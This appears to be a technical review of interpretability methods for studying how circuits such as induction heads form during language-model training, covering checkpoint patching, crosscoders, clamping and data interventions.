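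*Weight Patching* (2026) moves selected weights from a specialised model into the model it came from, mainly to study instruction following. It tests whether the transplanted heads or neurons reproduce an internal state that the specialised model uses to control its output. Unlike activation patching, transplanting weights can distinguish components whose parameters changed from later components that only receive a different signal. For the induction circuit, a researcher could begin by transplanting the query and key matrices of heads 1:6 and 1:7, and add the previous-token heads only if that failed.

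Transplanting activations or weights between two checkpoints requires both checkpoints to represent information in compatible directions. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that this condition fails in Pythia at around step 1,000. They tracked features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable patterns in the text. Most of these directions rotated by almost a right angle. A transplant between checkpoints from before and after this change could therefore fail even if both networks contained the same mechanism.

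A researcher can correct for a turn of this kind by running both checkpoints on the same text, storing the activations as rows of $H_{\text{early}}$ and $H_{\text{late}}$, and finding the rotation or reflection $Q$ that minimises

$$\lVert H_{\text{late}}\,Q - H_{\text{early}}\rVert^2$$

The text should not contain the behaviour under test. $Q$ is restricted to rotations and reflections because a more flexible map could learn part of the missing computation.

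Even with alignment, a transplant may disrupt the receiving network. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this in models that write out their arithmetic. Its authors combined the early layers of one checkpoint with the late layers of another and inserted activations from a problem with the opposite carry. They compared this with inserting activations from the same problem:

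$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(h_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(h_{\text{same input}})$$

Here $m$ measures how much the model prefers the digit that the opposite carry would give. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of crossing between checkpoints. The results showed no sign that later training had changed how the model represented carries, but with only 15 pairs of problems, the test could have missed a modest change.

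### Fine-tuning and the entity-tracking circuit

The most detailed cross-model comparison concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a narrower set of data. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. The models read sentences that place objects in seven labelled boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and then had to complete "Box F contains the". Guessing at random among the objects would be right 14 percent of the time.

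Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then tested the same heads in the other models by replacing the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (not fine-tuned) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
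| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1 percent or less, so the circuit's 72 heads had a specific function in every model. Their roles also stayed the same across models. They worked out the position of the correct object, passed that position on, and retrieved the object there. Prakash and colleagues confirmed this by inserting activations from other prompts. For example, when the inserted activations encoded a position, the model tended to name the object at that position in the current prompt.

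They then patched activations from the two arithmetic models into Llama-7B while all the models read the same prompt. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. But those heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs already reflect every earlier improvement. Replacing the outputs of the heads that transmit the position is a more informative test. This also improved accuracy substantially, although Llama-7B still had to fetch the object with its own heads. Those heads could therefore use better positional information without being fine-tuned.

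These results favour reweighting, but fine-tuning did more than strengthen the original 72 heads. Those heads alone improved from 0.66 to 0.73 in Goat and 0.72 in FLoat, which was about 40 percent of the full models' gain. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in these two models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads did the same jobs, so fine-tuning brought more heads into an existing algorithm, and the researchers found no new operation.

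Llama-7B was already far better than chance before fine-tuning, so the study can't show what happens at a boundary where a model first begins to perform a task. It also covers only one task.

### Features in a shared dictionary

Researchers need a candidate component before they can use amplification or patching. They can instead compare everything represented in a layer by training a sparse dictionary, which breaks each activation vector into a small number of features from a much larger set.

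Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint creates a matching problem. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) calls the matching error-prone, because dictionaries with different random seeds learn partly different features. A forum post, *sparse features through time*, reports more success with separate dictionaries on a small Pythia model. A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints. If $h^c(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$ for token $x$, the crosscoder approximates it as

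$$\hat h^c(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^c + b^c$$

Each feature $i$ has one activation $f_i(x)$, shared by all checkpoints, and a separate direction $d_i^c$ for each checkpoint $c$. The length of $d_i^c$ shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. A length that rises from near zero to a large value across a stage boundary may indicate a new computation, while growth from a small but non-zero length suggests stronger use of an existing one.

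Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion. Some features, mostly ones that responded to particular tokens, existed at random initialisation and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly. By then, the models' predictions had come close to the overall frequencies of tokens and token pairs. This resembles the end of the bigram stage in the small language model, though the matching step numbers mean little because the models and training procedures differ.

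In the larger model, previous-token features appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in most of their Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, which is around step 950. The two papers studied partly different model sizes, so the gap may not be exact. This gap may be because a single matching rule supplies information to many features that form later. If so, counting new features would overstate the number of new computations.

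A crosscoder can also make a new feature appear to exist at earlier checkpoints. It computes the shared activation $f_i(x)$ from all checkpoints together, so the later network's activations can determine when a feature is active. Suppose an induction feature responds to the second "D" in a text. The earlier network may represent only the letter "D", but the crosscoder can still use the direction for "D" to reconstruct part of the earlier activation. The induction feature then has a non-zero length at a checkpoint before induction exists. To check for this, a researcher can train a simple classifier on the earlier activations alone and test whether it can tell a repeated "D" from a first one.

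The length of a feature's direction doesn't show whether the network uses it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much removing each feature would reduce a model's preference for the grammatically correct verb. They call this the indirect effect, and they compare checkpoints by each one's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

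In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy rose from near chance to more than 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Across these checkpoints, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, while one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Many features mattered only at the last checkpoint, although accuracy had barely changed since 4 billion tokens. A network's features can therefore change without a visible change in behaviour.

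A feature's length and its effect on the answer are more informative together than separately. If a feature has a similar length at both checkpoints but affects the answer only at the later one, the information was available before the network used it for that task. Training may have connected the feature to later components or strengthened a weak connection. If both the length and the effect appear only at the later checkpoint, the feature itself may be the part that was missing earlier.

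Bayazit and colleagues caution that they estimated the effects from gradients, which doesn't guarantee a causal relationship. They trained crosscoders with three random seeds, and replacing real activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2 nats. In the small language model, an increase of 0.2 nats would equal half the fall in loss during the induction stage. A crosscoder with that much error might miss part of the mechanism the comparison is meant to find.

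### Shared features that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the usual way of training a crosscoder can make features look new when both networks contain them. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with the version trained for chat. In the crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most failed a closer test of whether they were.

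One cause is the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 whenever it occurs and a true strength of $s$ at some checkpoint. The crosscoder chooses a length $n$ that minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

$$(s-n)^2 + \lambda n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \max\left(0,\; s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature with a strength of 1 gets a length of 0.8, and a feature with a strength of 0.2 gets a length of zero. A feature that was present at one fifth of its later strength would therefore look entirely new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. It is a serious problem for judging stage boundaries because stronger use of an existing mechanism can be mistaken for a new mechanism.

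The other cause, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents the same concept with a separate feature for each network. The penalty is $f(n_1+n_2)$ for one shared feature with lengths $n_1$ and $n_2$, and $fn_1 + fn_2$ for two separate features. These are equal, so the training objective does not favor merging the two features. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with exactly the same direction.

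They propose testing each supposedly new feature with a method called Latent Scaling. It takes the feature's direction in the later model and finds the multiple of it that best explains each model's activations. The earlier model's multiple divided by the later model's estimates the feature's relative strength in the earlier model. In the example above, this ratio is 0.2, so the method recovers the strength that the crosscoder reduced to zero.

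Latent Scaling assumes that the feature points in roughly the same direction in both networks. This is reasonable for many fine-tuned models, but it would fail across the rotation of feature directions that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia. A feature that had only rotated would get a ratio near zero and again look new, so a researcher would have to align the activations first.

Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features directly instead of penalising their lengths. Two copies of a concept then use up two places, and weak features aren't pushed towards zero. Most of the chat-only features it found passed the test. To check their effect on behaviour, the researchers took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model and split them into a more specific half and a less specific half. They added each half to the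 base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Over the first nine tokens of a response, adding the more specific half reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's output by 50 percent, compared with 6 percent for the other half.

Even this improved crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Minder and colleagues leave that problem open, but amplification or a small transplant may help.

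### Controls for a stage boundary

The same four controls apply differently to each test.

| Control | Amplification | Patching | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | If scaling works as well at step 0, the search created the result | If the transplant works at step 0, it carries the whole behaviour itself | Including step 0 identifies features that existed before training |
| Two checkpoints inside one stage | Shows how much ordinary growth scaling can reproduce | Shows how large a transplant ordinary change requires | Gives a baseline for the number of apparently new features |
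| Several seeds | Repeat the training run and match heads by role | Repeat the training run and match heads by role | Repeat both the training run and the dictionary |
| Alignment | Unnecessary, because only one checkpoint is involved | Necessary for activations and weights, but not for attention patterns | Separate directions allow for rotation, but Latent Scaling needs alignment |

The pair of checkpoints inside one stage has to come from a period of training comparable to that of the pair that spans the boundary. According to *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), features in two Pythia models appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1 percent of training than afterwards. Almost any early boundary would therefore look important if compared with a quiet period late in training.

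For the induction stage of the small language model, the main comparison would be between steps 8,500 and 17,000, one doubling of training time. The control pairs would also each span one doubling, with steps 2,000 and 4,000 inside an earlier stage and steps 20,000 and 40,000 inside the last stage. If the main pair has more new features than both control pairs and needs a larger transplant, general drift is less likely to explain the changes.

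None of these studies, including those from 2026, applies the tests across a boundary defined by the LLC. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy and the similarity of activations, Ge and colleagues sampled checkpoints throughout training, and the study of transplanted attention patterns used jumps in the probability of the correct token. The fine-tuning papers compared models before and after further training. Hoogland and colleagues' closely spaced checkpoints would be suitable for trying all three tests on an LLC boundary.

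## Intervening during training

A saved checkpoint can show that part of a circuit exists, but not whether the other parts could have formed before it. To test this, researchers change the training run by supplying the part early, blocking it, or altering the data, and then check whether the transition happens earlier or later.

### Correcting a checkpoint or changing the run

The two-parameter network from the discussion of loss curves has to learn $ab = 1$, starting from $a = b = 0.01$. A researcher who wants to know how $a$ develops when $b$ doesn't limit it can take each checkpoint of an ordinary run, set $b$ to 1 and measure the loss. Or she can hold $b$ at 1 from the first step and train only $a$.

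| Time | Loss in the ordinary run | Same checkpoint with $b$ set to 1 | Run with $b$ held at 1 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.0003 |
| 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.03 | below 0.0001 |

The loss at the corrected checkpoints still falls slowly at first and drops late, as if $a$ had its own sudden transition. In the altered run, the loss falls smoothly from the start, so $a$ was slow only because $b$ was small. Changing the run tests what delayed a part, which correcting a checkpoint can't do because it only tests whether the part is already there.

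Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, make the same argument with three interacting vectors. They use a method they call clamping, which replaces chosen activations with fixed or ideal values at every training step while the rest of the network learns with those values in place.

### The phase change and smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues made an earlier attempt to move the transition. They had followed 34 transformers through training, and in all those with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before this window, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards, the gap stayed at about 0.4 nats. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. They call this the phase change.

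One-layer models showed none of these changes. This fits the idea that the transition needs heads in two layers, but Olsson and colleagues consider it weak evidence, since one-layer models could differ in many other ways. They therefore gave the networks the information that a previous-token head would normally provide. In their "smeared key" architecture, each head blends the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

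$$k'_j = m\,k_j + (1-m)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training adjusts $m$, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. If $m$ is 0, every key moves one position later, as in the recombination test described earlier, so a head that looks for "D" finds the token after "D" instead. If $m$ is 0.5, the head matches "D" and the token after it equally strongly.

With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. So the lack of previous-token information had been delaying the transition in ordinary two-layer models. But the models still had to adjust $m$ and learn to match and copy tokens during training, so the experiment doesn't show which of these abilities an ordinary network has just before its phase change. Researchers could test this by turning on smearing in a checkpoint saved just before the change.

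Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

### A few-shot task with a plateau

Singh and colleagues used a simpler task to study the parts of the circuit separately. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one of the images. The network had to give that image's label. The images came from 50 characters and the labels from a set of five. Labels were assigned at random in every sequence, so memorising which label went with which character did not help.

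The network was an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads. It first plateaued at about 50 percent accuracy and a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, compared with 20 percent and 1.61 for guessing among all five labels. The network had learned to guess one of the two labels in the sequence, but not to tell which was right. Then the loss dropped suddenly to near zero and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent. The network also did well on characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had not occurred together in training, so it had learned a general rule.

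The drop coincided with the formation of induction heads. In this task, a previous-token head stores each image's identity at the position of its label. An induction head then uses the final image to find the matching label and copies it.

### Heads that replace one another

All eight second-layer heads came to act as induction heads to some degree. Removing any one of them from the trained network barely changed its accuracy, and removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered it by only about 1 percentage point. Singh and colleagues then removed all but one of the second-layer heads. The network reached 98 percent accuracy with only Head 3 and 75 percent with only Head 2.

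Removing one head can make an important mechanism look irrelevant because the remaining heads compensate. A researcher who applies the removal test at a stage boundary should also remove groups of heads and test each head alone.

Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each of the eight heads could learn the task almost perfectly, but the loss dropped later than in the full network. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest to learn when trained alone. A head's late appearance therefore doesn't show that it needed more time to learn, and when a boundary occurs depends partly on how many heads are available.

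The first layer was redundant too. Each of its three previous-token heads could support at least one of the strongest induction heads without the other two. Composition scores, which Hoogland and colleagues used to trace early connections in their language model, identified the strongest links in this network but were otherwise much harder to interpret than the results of removing heads. This is a reason to be cautious about the early rise in those scores.

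### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues divide an induction circuit into five operations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's content into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right directions in the residual stream.
4. It matches its query to a key with the same content.
5. It copies the value at the matched position to the output.

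Singh and colleagues initially tried to supply the first layer by copying its weights from a finished network. The second layer learned much faster if that network had the same random initialisation as the one being trained. Networks with different initialisations store the same information in different directions, so the researchers clamped activations instead. For example, they supplied perfect matching by making the second-layer head put all its attention on the correct label throughout training.

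The clamped runs used only Head 3 in the second layer.

| Supplied in perfect form from the start | Loss while the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a drop |
| Previous-token attention (1) | A plateau, then a similar drop |
| All first-layer work (1 and 2) | A drop that takes about 38 percent as long |
| Copying (5 and the values in 3) | A short plateau, then a drop that takes about a quarter as long |
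| All first-layer work and copying | A nearly exponential fall |
| Matching (1, 2, 4 and the queries and keys in 3) | A smooth exponential fall |

Supplying previous-token attention alone hardly helped, because the second layer still had no usable copy of the previous token. Smeared keys instead put the previous token's information directly into the keys, which covers operations 1 and 2 and part of operation 3.

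Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop probably comes from three interacting subcircuits: one in the first layer, one that matches queries to keys, and one that copies the label. Each improves smoothly when the other two are in place. Earlier explanations focused on the first layer and the matching, and often treated copying as easy.

Changing the task confirmed that copying matters. The loss dropped later with either more characters or more labels, so the loss curve alone does not distinguish the two changes. In the clamped runs, more characters slowed learning of the match but not the copy, and more labels did the reverse.

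### What smooth growth leaves open

A subcircuit that improves smoothly may still have started from nothing. In the three-vector example, the network learns vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ whose combined product must equal that of the targets $a^*$, $b^*$ and $c^*$. If a researcher clamps $b$ and $c$ to their targets, $a$ obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \lVert b^*\rVert^2\,\lVert c^*\rVert^2\,(a^* - a)$$

So $a$ moves straight towards its target from any starting point, and the loss falls exponentially even if $a$ begins at a right angle to $a^*$, where no rescaling of $a$ would have helped. The smooth curves therefore don't show that the sudden drop came from reweighting a weak circuit that had been there since the start.

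These results are compatible with recombination but don't establish it, because three parts that grow together can produce the same drop as finished parts that training connects. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to go back to the checkpoints of the ordinary run. Singh and colleagues did this by measuring the loss after giving each checkpoint a perfect induction attention pattern, and again after giving it only perfect previous-token attention. The loss fell earlier with the full induction pattern, which suggests that copying became usable before the rest of the circuit was ready.

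The plateau at 50 percent also supports this, since the network must already have been using the labels in the sequence. But first-layer heads contributed directly to the output at that time, so the early copying may not have come from the later induction heads. The evidence best fits a mixture, in which the network could already copy to some extent before the drop but was still learning to match.

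### Changing the training data

Data interventions change how much the network gains from induction without changing the architecture. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) describes this gain in terms of frequency, the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability, the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before.

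In the 12 tokens "Mr D urs ley was proud . Mr D urs ley smiled", four are repeats, so the frequency is 0.33. "Mr", "D" and "urs" are followed by the same token both times, but "ley" is not, so the reliability is 0.75.

Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on text generated from real bigram statistics, each with a different combination of the two numbers. Whether induction heads formed depended on both. The fitted boundary, where the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of one half, is

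$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The reliability required for induction heads to form is 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Data with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contain as many repeated pairs as data with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but induction heads formed only with the more reliable data. Repetition wasn't sufficient by itself. When each token was independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although other measures showed some induction-like behaviour.

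On natural text, the batch size $B$ and the context length $C$ predicted when induction heads began to form:

$$\text{training steps} \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Doubling the batch size makes them appear after 23 percent fewer steps but 55 percent more tokens. An intervention can therefore seem to speed up or delay a transition depending on whether training is measured in steps or tokens, so comparisons between runs should keep both settings fixed. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula held for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

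*Patterning* reports a data intervention in the same 3-million-parameter architecture that Hoogland and colleagues studied. The researchers used susceptibilities to find tokens associated with the induction circuit and multiplied those tokens' contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of 4, they formed earlier and matched more strongly, and there were often three instead of one or two.

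Previous-token attention changed in a similar way. If the previous-token heads had developed for other reasons and joined the circuit later, removing the reward for induction should have left them largely intact. This suggests that the two halves of the circuit develop partly together. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the method selected tokens by a pattern that also involves word endings, so giving those tokens no weight may have removed other reasons to attend to the previous token.

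### Removing the phase change from a larger model

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar intervention to models with a billion parameters. It excluded from the loss every token that completes a pair already seen in the text. These tokens, 31.7 percent of the total, remained in the input, but the models were not trained to predict them.

In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads rose suddenly, early in training, to a prefix-matching score above 80 percent. In the altered model, only one head reached that score, and it did so gradually. At step 5,000, the ordinary model completed repeated random sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy and the altered model with 13.3 percent. A control model that lost the same number of tokens at random positions reached 93.5 percent, so the altered model's low accuracy came from which tokens it lost, not from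 the reduced training signal.

The altered model could still learn from examples when the answer wasn't in the text, such as answering "Cairo" when given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". Across 34 such tasks, the altered model averaged 19.5 percent accuracy and the ordinary one 20.6 percent. On prompts where no example shared the correct answer, so copying couldn't help, the altered model averaged 22.1 percent and the ordinary one 15.1 percent. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time on those prompts.

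This weakens the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models. Several abilities can improve around the same stage boundary without depending on the same circuit. The comparison between losses at tokens 50 and 500 is also less general than its name suggests. When Şahin and colleagues restricted it to tokens that induction can't predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared.

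They also looked for traces of induction at random initialisation. They took an early layer's output, which contained previous-token information, from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that then scored highest were also among the top five at the end of training. Random weights can thus favour certain heads for a later role, so the amplification test needs random initialisation as its baseline.

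The main comparison used one random seed per model, though two additional seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. The control with random positions stopped at step 5,000.

### Different routes to the same behaviour

An altered network may also solve the task in a different way, in which case the experiment reveals little about the original transition. Singh and colleagues saw this when they clamped a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label. The network still learned the task smoothly, by copying both labels and then subtracting the wrong one. A researcher who looked only at the loss would have concluded that attending to the right label was unnecessary.

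Building an ability into a model can have a similar effect. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in component for copying from the context. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, but at a sequence length of 128 they had only 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

Small changes in the data can determine which rule a network learns. In a second experiment in *Patterning*, transformers had to decide whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. The training data omitted sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right by counting brackets. On the omitted sequences, 100 networks averaged 31 percent accuracy, because most of them only counted. After the researchers added more sequences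 that were almost correctly nested, all 100 networks learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4 percent. Adding sequences with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised it to 49.7 percent. Counting and checking the nesting both classify all the added examples correctly, so training accuracy would not have shown which rule a network had learned.

After an intervention, researchers should therefore check that the altered network contains the same circuit as the original. Intervening later would also help, because the network would have less time to develop a different circuit. The smeared-key, clamping and data experiments all began at the first training step, but a researcher could restart the small language model from step 8,500 and first let only the strengths of existing mechanisms change, as in the test for reweighting. If induction doesn't develop, the researcher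 could also let the key matrices of heads 1:6 and 1:7 change. Clamping perfect matching in a separate run from the same checkpoint would then show whether those heads could already copy or still had to learn.
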